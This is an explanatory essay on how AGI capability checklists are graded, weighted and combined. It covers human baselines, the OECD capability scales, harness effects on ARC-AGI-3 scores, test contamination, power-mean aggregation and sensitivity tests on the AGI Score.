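A tester who counts only fully correct answers would see almost no ability at first and then a steep rise, even if the model's accuracy on single digits improved steadily. But Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks, even with continuous metrics, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold. So a sudden gain on a checklist may be real, but the score alone can't show whether it is.

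### The grader's judgement

Many items have no numerical cut-off, so the tester has to set the standard. To grade a synthetic voice, for example, the tester has it say sentences such as "Wait, you mean the tickets were free this whole time?" and decides whether it sounds natural. To grade the flow of ideas, the tester counts how many uses for a pencil the system can list in a minute, and gives the point if it lists at least as many as a typical well-educated adult would. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how many that is, so the tester has to find out or guess.

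The standard also varies between items. A system must match an average well-educated adult on the speed items, but must reach the 90th percentile for full marks in induction. The science items compare it with students who chose to take an AP exam. The definition of AGI refers to a single well-educated adult, but testing one person would not produce all these pass marks.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to disagree about the grades. They suggest that different people publish their own estimates of the AGI Score and let readers decide whether the grading is reasonable. They publish one set of grades and don't report how often two graders would agree.

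Someone building a checklist can measure how consistently it is graded by having two people grade the same answers separately. Suppose each of them passes 70% of the answers. If their decisions were unrelated, they would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If they actually agree on 85% of the answers, they have covered (85 − 58) / (100 − 58) = 64% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. This measure is called Cohen's kappa and would be written as 0.64. The two graders should then discuss the answers they disagreed on, since an unclear pass mark may be the cause.

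### Comparing a system with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues would replace fixed cut-offs with results from people who take the same tests. They propose a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They want to capture the range of human ability, but they exclude children and people with less schooling because many real tasks depend on knowledge and skills that develop through education.

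The people and the system should get the same instructions, sample answers, response format and tools. The tester must combine the results within each faculty before calculating the share of people that the system outperforms. The simplest way is to add up or average the task scores. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty along with each test-taker's ability, might give more reliable results.

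A human baseline makes a score easier to interpret, since 86% on a reading test could be excellent or poor depending on how well people do on it. The choice of people also matters. A system that outperforms 60% of adults who finished secondary school might outperform only 40% of university graduates, and "well-educated adult" could describe either group.

Percentiles can also conceal progress. Suppose people's scores on a test follow a bell curve with an average of 85%, and about two-thirds of them fall between 82% and 88%. A system that improves from 82% to 88% moves from about the 16th percentile to the 84th. A system that improves from 30% to 70% stays at the bottom, because almost everyone still does better. Percentiles avoid the sudden jump from fail to pass at a single score, but they still change little when a system improves outside the human range.

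Percentiles estimated from a human sample are least reliable at the extremes. In a sample of 200 people, only two are in the top 1%. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile, rather than the best score in the sample, as their example of a very strong result because the uncertainty around the best score is hard to calculate. They add that even a result at the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny, since a practical sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

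ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, shows how much a baseline depends on these choices. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the games, tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. It set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who finished. Leaving out people who got stuck probably makes the baseline harder to beat than a median for everyone who tried.

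ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them efficiently enough to get full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from official game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A system that scored 60% on them would be above the average tester but still well short of a perfect score.

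### Levels described in words

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) took another approach with its AI Capability Indicators. Over five years, more than 50 experts developed scales for nine human abilities. Each scale has five levels, each with a written description of what systems at that level can do accurately and consistently.

On the vision scale, for example, a level 3 system can cope with some variation in lighting and in how objects look. A level 4 system can cope with significant variation and tell similar kinds of object apart, and a level 5 system matches human vision. The OECD released a trial version of the scales in June 2025, but it had finalised the ratings in November 2024, so they describe the systems of that time.

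| Scale | Rating in late 2024 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 3 for the best language models | Tests from about half of the field's 40 or so types of task |
| Social interaction | 2 for ChatGPT 4o | Analysis of several well-known systems |
| Problem solving | For language models, 3 for handling everyday language but closer to 1 for the problems they can solve | Existing AI tests, human tests and example systems |
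| Creativity | Up to 3 | Examples, since no comprehensive test existed |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Three tests, with an estimate of how much each question demands |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Mostly 3 | Analysis of how the systems are designed |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications and judgements about 32 component abilities |

The other two scales cover handling objects and robotic intelligence.

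With written levels, experts can rate abilities that have no good test. A policymaker can also understand "copes with some variation in lighting" more easily than a score on an unfamiliar test. But the experts have to decide what "some" means. They also have to combine several abilities into one level, which was difficult for problem solving because language models understood questions much better than they solved them.

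The same number can mean different things on different scales. In vision, level 5 is human performance. In creativity, level 4 matches the general population, and level 5 requires work on par with world-class creators. Level 5 in language includes learning any language from a small amount of data, which most people can't do. A system at level 3 on all three scales therefore isn't equally far from human ability on each.

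The evidence is also uneven. The OECD rated knowledge, learning and memory by examining how systems were built, so the rating depends partly on whether experts understood what those designs made possible. For the component abilities in vision, the experts used the research literature, a survey of computer scientists, and answers from ChatGPT 4o. The literature and survey are useful for checking the chatbot's answers, which might be wrong about what AI can do.

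CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* notes that many of the domains have little test data, especially those involving social reasoning or physical dexterity. The OECD plans formal expert surveys and new tests, and intends to publish a full version once it has collected feedback and developed a systematic way to update the ratings. A later paper, OECD (2026), already uses the scales to estimate how exposed different occupations are to AI, so errors in the ratings could affect predictions about jobs.

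### What counts as the system

A tester also has to decide which tools and settings a system can use. Hendrycks and colleagues decide this item by item. For example, they turn off external tools when testing arithmetic or whether a system makes up facts, but allow search for questions about current affairs, so a system can't take the whole exam with a single search setting.

For long-term memory, the tester shows the system something, such as a short story or a phone number, and asks about it in a new session after what Hendrycks and colleagues call 48 hours' or a week's worth of experiences. The new session stops the system from rereading the earlier conversation. They don't allow external tools, but they don't specify whether that includes a chatbot's saved notes about its user, which could change the score. If a user says "always use the Oxford comma" and the chatbot saves this as a note,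 it might get credit for following preferences if the tester leaves the notes on, but probably not if the tester deletes them.

Thinking time creates a similar problem. A system that reasons for several minutes may do better on logic puzzles, but the delay counts against it on speed items. A tester who picks the best setting for each item could produce a total that the system can't reach with any one setting. Hendrycks and colleagues report using GPT-5's "Auto" mode, in which the system chooses how long to think.

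The most dramatic example comes from ARC-AGI-3. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published the model's results with two harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what a model can remember and which tools it can use during a test. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward notes that it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI features designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to shorten long conversations while keeping earlier work available.

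| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, at different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranged from 36 percentage points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

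OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support OpenAI's claim that memory settings make a large difference.

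ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses because they have different uses. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter is better for finding out what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

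That last requirement seems too strict if the goal is a fair comparison with people. The human players could remember their thinking from one move to the next, so a model that keeps its reasoning is closer to their situation. But ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's software preserves, which makes it harder to know what helped.

Other tools can give the model an advantage over human players. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes and predict the guards' patrols. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG result as the performance of the model and its tools together.

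People can easily lose track of these differences when they share scores. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that many people, including the journalist's own publication, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still much better, but the mismatched comparison added 37 points to its lead.

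The safest approach for a checklist is to choose the settings before testing, use the same ones for every item where possible, and list the exceptions beside the score. If a developer's own harness gives a very different result, the tester can report both results.

### Contamination

A system can also pass a test because it has already seen the answers. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident when a model trains on web pages that include the test. Hendrycks and colleagues say companies sometimes also try to improve their results by training on questions very similar or identical to those in a test.

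One recommended check for memorisation is to rephrase the questions or use new ones that are similar but distinct. Suppose the pass mark is 85%, and a system gets 92% on the original questions but 78% on rephrased versions. It may have memorised the originals, but the new wording might also be harder. The tester can check by giving both versions to people. If people do equally well on both, memorisation becomes the more likely explanation.

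Rephrasing questions is less useful if a company has trained its model on thousands of similar ones. The model could then do well on reworded questions without having the broad ability the test is supposed to measure. Burnell and colleagues therefore want several kinds of task for each faculty, with different structures and formats, as well as private questions the system hasn't seen.

Private questions make a result harder for outsiders to check. Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of Raven's matrices to test induction, so other researchers can't repeat the same test without access to them. Burnell and colleagues suggest having an independent party audit the tasks and the results. The auditor could check that the questions are fair and the grading is correct without making the questions public. The tester would still need to replace the questions periodically, because a company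 could save them when the tester sends them to its model.

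## Weighting the items and adding them up

Each of the AGI Score's ten domains is worth up to 10 points, and the total is their sum. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 these scores:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
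| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **+30** |

Reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing account for 19 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained. In three domains it did no better than GPT-4.

The domains have equal weights, but item weights vary. Speed has ten items worth 1 point each, while long-term memory retrieval has two, worth 6 and 4 points.

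| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Producing ideas and words quickly | 6 |
| Transcribing speech | 4 |
| Working out hidden rules (induction) | 4 |
| Not making up facts | 4 |
| Deduction | 2 |
| Planning | 1 |
| Judging simple patterns in music | 1 |
| Moving a pointer | 1 |

Transcribing speech counts four times as much toward the total score as planning. A system that lost its ability to plan but learned to draw circles quickly with a mouse would keep the same total.

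Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal domain weights to prioritise breadth. They say that any score needs a set of weights and that sets other than theirs could be reasonable. Giving all 47 items the same weight, for example, would make speed 21% of the total and memory retrieval 4%. GPT-5 would score 54%, and GPT-4 would stay at 27%.

### Where weights come from

Economists and statisticians have argued for decades about how to weight composite indicators, which combine several measures into one number. The Human Development Index, for example, combines income, education and life expectancy. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes the main ways to choose weights and concludes that all of them involve value judgements.

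Most composite indicators use equal weights. Equal weights are easy to explain, but the OECD warns that they can hide a lack of evidence or agreement about what matters. Their effect also depends on how the items are grouped. If a list with ten equally weighted domains split mathematics into algebra and geometry, mathematics would count for 2/11 of the total instead of 1/10.

Experts can also set the weights. In the budget allocation method, each expert divides 100 points among the items, giving more to those they consider important. The OECD recommends this for at most 10 to 12 items, because people find it hard to weigh more than that at once. An expert could weight the ten domains of the AGI Score this way but not all 47 items, so the organisers would have to run a second round within each domain.

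Experts who weight the domains differently can produce very different totals. Suppose one expert gives long-term memory storage 30 points and divides the other 70 equally among the nine remaining domains. GPT-5 would then score 44% instead of 57%. The organisers could average the experts' weights, but they should also publish the range.

A third option is to calculate weights from the results. Principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, finds the combination of items that best captures the differences between the systems tested. Items that rise and fall with many others tend to get large weights. This is a poor method for an AGI checklist because it gives no weight to an item on which every system scores zero, since that item doesn't distinguish between them. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so the method would ignore it, even though Hendrycks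 and colleagues consider it perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI.

Another statistical method, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country or system the weights that produce its highest score. The rationale is that a country may do well in some areas because it chose to concentrate on them. Without limits on the weights, the method could put all of GPT-5's weight on mathematics and give it a score of 100%.

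Testers could also give more weight to the items they can measure most reliably. The OECD points out that this favours whatever is easy to measure. On an AGI checklist, it would shift weight from social skills to arithmetic.

If the score is meant to predict how well a system does some kind of work, the tester can do better than any of these by basing the weights on how often the work requires each ability. A score for office assistants might give a lot of weight to remembering instructions and almost none to rhythm. It would no longer be a score for general intelligence, but people could check whether its weights were right.

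### Counting the same weakness twice

When two items measure the same ability, that ability's real weight is the sum of theirs. A system that can't take in images loses at least 12 points: 7 of the 10 for visual processing, 4 for visual working memory, and 1 for naming objects in a slideshow. It can still earn the other 3 visual processing points, which are for generating pictures and videos. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tests involve several abilities at once, and say this reflects how intelligence works.

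A common response is to give less weight to items whose results correlate. The OECD advises caution, citing an index of how ready countries were for online business. In 2003, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. These could still be separate steps in adopting the technology, and a country could have taken the first without the second. Similarly, language models' results on reading and mathematics may correlate because larger models are better at both, even though they are different abilities. A list maker has to consider whether a system could plausibly have one ability without the other, as well as how often the two have occurred together so far.

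### Weight and influence

Even without double counting, an item's weight may be a poor guide to how much it affects the results. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration. She wants all three to matter equally, so she gives each a third of the weight.

In the first version of the example, the three scores are unrelated, but publication scores have a variance of 7, while the other two each have a variance of 1. Publications then explain about 78% of the differences in the total, and teaching and administration explain less than 2% each. Colleagues differ so little in teaching that it hardly changes their rank.

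The dean can fix this by rescaling the scores to have equal variances. But suppose teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7, and neither is correlated with publications. Teaching and administration would then each have a squared correlation of about 0.66 with the total, compared with 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that the dean values teaching almost three times as much as publications.

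Paruolo and colleagues measure an item's influence as the proportion by which the variation in the total would shrink, on average, if everyone had the same score on that item. They call this the item's main effect. When the total rises in a straight line with the item's score, the main effect equals the squared correlation between the two. The main effects can add up to more than 100% because related items share some of their influence.

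The same thing could happen with an AGI checklist. Suppose that, across many AI systems, nine of its ten domains correlate with one another at 0.7, and the tenth, memory storage, is unrelated to the rest. All ten have the same variance, and each has a weight of 10%.

| | Each of the nine | Memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Stated weight | 10% | 10% |
| Share of the variance in the total | 11% | 2% |
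| Main effect | 72% | 2% |

To give memory storage as large a main effect as the others, the tester would have to raise its weight to 42%. Changing the weights may not work for real indices. Paruolo and colleagues examined six, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that the stated and actual importance of items often differed a lot. In most cases, no set of non-negative weights adding up to 100% would have given the items their stated importance.

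This matters when people use the score to rank models, because a domain with a tenth of the weight may have almost no effect on the order. Someone estimating the distance to AGI looks at the total itself, where memory storage has its full effect. A system that scores zero on memory storage loses 10 points, as GPT-5 did, even if every other system also scores zero. Giving memory storage 42% of the weight would make the ranking more balanced, but the total would be hard to defend as a measure of distance.

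### Ways of combining the scores

Once the weights are set, the tester has to decide whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Suppose System A scores 5 out of 10 in each of two domains, and System B scores 9 in one and 1 in the other.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 50% | 30% |
| Harmonic mean | 50% | 18% |
| Minimum | 50% | 10% |
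| At least 4 in each domain | Pass | Fail |

The plain average is a compensatory total, since System B's strength fully makes up for its weakness. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product, which for System B is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. With ten domains, it is the tenth root of the product of all ten scores. The harmonic mean is stricter still. To calculate it for System B, the tester averages the reciprocals of the scores, 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, and takes the reciprocal of the result.

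A one-point gain raises a plain average by the same amount in any domain, but it raises a geometric mean more in a domain where the score is low. If System B improves its weak domain from 1 to 2, its geometric mean rises from 30% to 42%. If it improves its strong domain from 9 to 10 instead, the mean rises to only 32%. The OECD notes that this gives countries a reason to work on their weakest areas, and it would give AI developers the same incentive.

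A geometric mean still allows some compensation, since a system with scores of 10 and 2.5 gets the same 50% as System A. The OECD therefore argues that a weight in either average is an exchange rate between items, not a measure of their importance. Ruling out compensation requires another kind of method.

One such method looks only at which system does better in each domain. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 in seven domains and ties in three, so it ranks higher under any weighting that gives some weight to at least one of the seven. This avoids trading points in mathematics for points in memory, but it doesn't measure the gap between the two systems or how far either is from AGI.

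A tester can also use the lowest score as the total, or require a minimum score in every domain. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a lowest score of zero, so the first method would show no progress between them. Requiring at least 5 in every domain would fail both systems. Counting the domains that reach 5 would give two for GPT-4 and five for GPT-5, but that count is also compensatory, since a pass in one domain can offset a failure in another.

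### Fourati's measure

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, but they add up the scores for its parts as if the parts were independent. They warn that a system could score 90% with a zero for memory storage and still be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten domain scores beside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the sum instead. He uses the power mean, a family of averages that includes most of the rules above. For n domain scores between 0 and 1, the formula is:

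M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The tester raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1, this is the plain average. With p = 0.5, the tester averages the square roots and squares the answer. For System B, the square roots are 0.95 and 0.32, their average is 0.63, and squaring that gives 0.40. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which Fourati uses for p = 0. With p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

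Fourati argues that the plain average is too generous to uneven systems. The minimum is too strict for tracking progress because it ignores every improvement outside the weakest domain. The harmonic mean is close to zero for both models. He averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing a single value.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
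| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati used a version of GPT-5's profile that adds up to 58%. The extra point is in working memory. The summary table in one version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper lists 5 points for this domain, but the item scores in the same version add up to 4: 2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for images and 1 for combining senses. With the 57% profile, which matches the item scores, Fourati's measure comes to about 23%.

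Fourati's case rests on the claim that mental abilities depend on one another. He cites research in which limits on children's working memory and processing speed hold back their reasoning, and he notes that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. The research on children supports him better, because correlations between people's scores don't show that a weakness in one ability limits another.

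People tend to have fairly even profiles, which may also explain why adding up the parts, as most intelligence tests do, works tolerably well for them. Few test-takers have perfect mathematics and no memory at all, so a reader can infer a fair amount about each part from someone's total. That isn't possible with GPT-5's total, because its domain scores range from 0 to 10. This is a good reason to distrust the sum for AI systems, but it doesn't show which rule should replace it.

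The average over p has a weakness of its own, because the result depends heavily on the chosen range. GPT-5 averages about 46% for values of p between 0 and 1, and about 1% for values between −1 and 0. Fourati's 24% is roughly halfway between the two, so someone who thought negative values too strict could nearly double the score by leaving them out. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would get 90% from the plain average and about 38% from Fourati's measure.

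It's also hard to say what the 24% average means. The plain average of 58% is the share of the available points that GPT-5 earned, and the minimum of 0% is its result in its worst domain. The 24% combines many assumptions about how far abilities can make up for one another, and no system works in all of these ways at once. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence. He suggests publishing the plain average as well, and treats the curve of M(p) as a way to see how quickly a score falls as the rule gets stricter. Using the curve this way seems sounder than relying on the single figure. He also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles.

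### The problem with zero

A geometric mean multiplies the domain scores together, so a single score of zero makes the whole mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one in a million. He chose this value to keep the calculation stable without affecting the other scores. But when a domain does score zero, the floor has a large effect on the total.

The table below uses GPT-5's 57% profile and changes only the number that stands in for memory storage.

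| Memory storage | Plain average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 57% | 15% | 23% |
| One in a thousand | 57% | 31% | 28% |
| One in a hundred | 57% | 39% | 36% |
| 1 point out of 10 | 58% | 49% | 48% |

In the first three rows GPT-5 has exactly the same abilities. The geometric mean more than doubles because the tester picked a different floor.

The floor can change which system ranks higher. A hypothetical system that scores 2 out of 10 in every domain gets 20% under all these rules. Its geometric mean is higher than GPT-5's when the floor is one in a million and lower when the floor is one in a thousand. The floor also affects how much progress there seems to be from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-4 scores zero in four domains, so GPT-5's geometric mean is about 66 times as high as GPT-4's with a floor of one in a million, and about four times as high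 with a floor of one in a hundred.

In the last row, GPT-5 gains its first point for memory storage. The plain average rises by 1 percentage point, while the geometric mean, with the one-in-a-million floor, rises by 34. A second point would add less than 4 more to the geometric mean. A developer could therefore make a system look far more general by teaching it enough to earn its first point, perhaps by getting it to remember a short list overnight. Fourati describes a similar jump when he raises GPT-5's memory storage to 30% in a hypothetical future model. A good part of that jump comes from raising the score above the floor, though he takes it as a sign of how much a bottleneck matters.

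Fourati says that the floor can stand for the smallest ability a test can detect. On that reading, one in a million is far too low. A system that fails all 200 questions on a test could still have a long-run accuracy of about 1.5%, since a system that accurate would fail them all about once in 20 attempts. Hendrycks and colleagues award points in whole numbers, so a zero for memory storage means only that the system didn't earn the first point. A floor of half a point would put GPT-5's geometric mean at about 45%. That figure still depends on a guess, but the guess is about the test rather than a number chosen to keep the formula from breaking down.

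The problem gets worse when testers apply the rule to items as well as domains. Fourati recalculated GPT-5's domain scores using geometric means of the items, weighted by their points. Its reasoning score fell from 70% to 19% because it had failed the item on adapting to feedback. Its auditory processing score fell from 60% to 1.4% because it couldn't tell sounds apart, keep a rhythm or judge music, even though it had full marks for transcribing speech and two-thirds for its voice. Fourati sees these results as evidence that even his 24% is too high. They could just as well show that the rule is wrong for auditory items, since a dictation program doesn't need a sense of rhythm.

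### When a weakest-link rule is justified

The right rule for combining scores on a checklist depends on whether strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another in the work being assessed. A decathlete can make up for a slow 1,500 metres with a long javelin throw because the events are separate, but a translator who reads French perfectly still can't translate it into English without being able to write English.

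The system with full marks in nine domains and nothing for memory storage could do 90% of tasks if each task needed one domain and tasks were spread evenly across all ten. This matches the plain average. If every task needed all ten domains, the system could do none, which matches the minimum. If each task needed three domains chosen at random, it could do 70%, so the plain average would be too high and the geometric mean, at 25% with Fourati's floor, much too low.

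Real work is probably somewhere in between, depending on the job. A system without long-term memory storage could answer a tax question but might struggle to manage a client's accounts for a year, so a strict rule makes sense for managing the accounts but not for answering the question. Nobody has shown that most intellectual work needs all ten of the AGI Score's domains at once, and it's hard to see why much of it would need musical judgement or a quick reaction time.

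Even when a task needs an ability, a workaround such as searchable notes may substitute for it. The case for a strict rule therefore depends on evidence that such workarounds fail.

A strict rule also needs scores that mean roughly the same thing in each domain. Fourati applied his measure to 17 published AI tests, including two sets of mathematics problems. GPT-5.1 scored 94% on AIME 2025, a school competition, and 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of especially difficult contest problems. Its plain average over the 17 tests was 58%, but its harmonic mean was only about 11%, mainly because of the 1%. That score reflects how hard the test was and doesn't show that GPT-5.1 lacked mathematical ability. A weakest-link rule lowers the total for a very hard test just as it does for a missing ability, so the tester has to make sure that a low score means the same kind of failure in every domain, for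 example by comparing each score with people's results.

Measurement errors also matter more under a strict rule. One unlucky result lowers a plain average by only a few points, but it can determine the minimum on its own. As with an item that has several tests, the chance of failing at least one domain grows with the number of domains. A system with an independent 95% chance of passing each of ten domains will fail at least one about 40% of the time.

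Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching a well-educated adult across the whole range of abilities, so calling a system AGI requires some form of all-must-pass rule. At that threshold, adding up the domain scores and taking the lowest one give the same result, because a total of 100% is possible only with full marks in every domain. The dispute over whether strong domains can make up for weak ones concerns totals below 100%, and all published scores are in that range.

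For those scores, a tester could combine the two approaches by requiring a minimum in a few essential domains and adding up the rest. A checklist for AI that runs projects on its own might require at least 5 out of 10 for reasoning, memory storage and avoiding made-up facts, but subtract only a point or two for a poor ear for music. The tester would have to name the essential domains before seeing any results and, for each one, give an example of a task that fails without it. GPT-5 would fail this checklist on memory storage and on made-up facts, for which it got 0 of 4 points, even if its mathematics or speech improved.

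## Testing how far the total depends on the items

A tester can check how much the total depends on the list of items by changing the list and recalculating. This sensitivity test requires only the published scores, so anyone can run it on the AGI Score with a spreadsheet.

1. Write down the changes to the list that a reasonable person might defend.
2. Drop each domain in turn and average the rest.
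3. Merge domains that may measure one ability, and split domains that may measure several.
4. Draw many sets of random weights and calculate the total with each set.
5. Report the lowest and highest totals, the spread under random weights, and any systems that changed places.

The tester should finish the first step before calculating anything. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten domains into groups, and someone who sees the totals first can pick the grouping that suits their argument.

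### Dropping, merging and splitting domains

GPT-5 scores 57 out of 100. Without mathematics, where it got full marks, it scores 47 out of 90, or 52.2%. Without long-term memory storage, where it got nothing, it scores 57 out of 90, or 63.3%. Dropping any other domain gives a total between these two. With n domains, dropping one moves the total by the difference between the total and that domain's percentage score, divided by n − 1. For memory storage, that is (57 − 0) / 9 = 6.3 points.

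Leaving out speed is easier to defend than leaving out memory storage. Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty, and without it GPT-5 gets 60%. Few people would leave out memory storage, so the 63.3% GPT-5 gets without it mainly shows how much its zero on that item lowers the total.

Merging domains can have a larger effect. Someone could argue that general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics belong in one domain because they are all school subjects that a language model learns from text. Hendrycks and colleagues group the three as areas where AI systems benefit from vast training data. The merged domain would score 9.67, the average of 9, 10 and 10. With eight domains instead of ten, GPT-5 would get 47.1%. Merging working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval instead would give a single memory domain with a score of 2.67, and GPT-5 would get 64.6%.

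Splitting a domain into several gives its contents more weight in the total. Each of the five topics in mathematics could be its own domain, as could each of the three kinds of memory storage.

| Change to the list | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 57.0% | 30.0 |
| Drop reading and writing | 23.3% | 52.2% | 28.9 |
| Drop mathematics | 25.6% | 52.2% | 26.7 |
| Drop memory storage | 30.0% | 63.3% | 33.3 |
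| Merge knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 18.8% | 47.1% | 28.3 |
| Merge the three memory domains | 28.8% | 64.6% | 35.8 |
| Split mathematics into five | 30.7% | 69.3% | 38.6 |
| Split memory storage into three | 22.5% | 47.5% | 25.0 |

GPT-5's abilities are the same in every row, but its total ranges from 47% to 69%.

The tester can also drop one item at a time while keeping each domain at 10% of the total. For most of the 47 items, this changes GPT-5's total by about a percentage point or less. The largest changes come from memory retrieval, which has only two items. GPT-5 would get 59.7% without the item on made-up facts and 53% without the one on producing ideas and words quickly. An item in a domain with few items therefore deserves more scrutiny than one of the ten speed items.

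A test like this can put limits on how much adding a missing ability would change the total, but it can't show how a system would do on that ability. For example, adding an eleventh domain with the same weight as the others would give GPT-5 a total of 51.8% if it scored zero there and 60.9% if it got full marks.

### Random weights

One way to draw random weights is to cut a stick at nine random points and use each of the ten pieces' share of the total length as a weight. This method makes every set of ten weights that adds up to 100% equally likely. On average, the largest weight is 29% and the smallest is 1%.

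The average total over all these sets is the plain average, 57% for GPT-5. The spread around it has a simple formula:

standard deviation of the total = σ / √(n + 1)

Here n is the number of domains, and σ is the standard deviation of the system's domain scores. For GPT-5, σ is 31.3 percentage points, so the total has a standard deviation of 31.3 / √11 = 9.4 points.

The formula follows from the variances and covariances of the weights. Each weight has an average of 1/n and a variance of (n − 1) / (n²(n + 1)). Because the weights must add up to 1, a larger weight for one domain leaves less for the others, so any two weights have a covariance of −1 / (n²(n + 1)). Multiplying each variance by the square of its domain's score and each covariance by the product of the two domains' scores, then adding the terms for every ordered pair of domains, gives a variance of σ² / (n + 1) for the total.

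The choice of weights affects the total more when a system's domain scores are uneven. If a system scored 57% in every domain, σ would be zero and no set of weights could change its total. More domains reduce the spread of totals, because one large weight is less likely to determine most of the total. With 40 domains as uneven as GPT-5's ten, the standard deviation of the total would be 4.9 points.

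About two-thirds of the random sets of weights give GPT-5 a total between 48% and 66%, and nearly a quarter give it a total below 50%. The claim that GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI therefore depends partly on the weights, even for someone who accepts every domain score.

Some of these random sets of weights are implausible, such as one that gives speed 60% of the total. A tester can keep the weights closer to equal by drawing them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares. Its parameter α is 1 for the stick method, and higher values make the weights more even. The standard deviation of the total becomes σ / √(αn + 1). With α = 10, most weights are between 7% and 13%, and the standard deviation for GPT-5 falls to 3.1 points.

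The tester should report how they drew the weights, because small differences in method can change the result. For example, drawing ten numbers between 0 and 1 and dividing each by their sum also gives weights that add up to 100%. But these weights tend to be more even than those from the stick method, so GPT-5's spread would be only about 6 points.

None of these figures includes errors in the tests themselves. The 9.4 points describe disagreement about weights among people who accept the same scores.

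### Firm rankings and fragile totals

GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 in every domain, so changing the weights can't put GPT-4 ahead. The weights do affect the size of the gap, which would be zero if all the weight went to the three domains where they tie, and 70 points if it all went to reasoning. Under uniform random weights, the gap averages 30 points with a standard deviation of 7.9.

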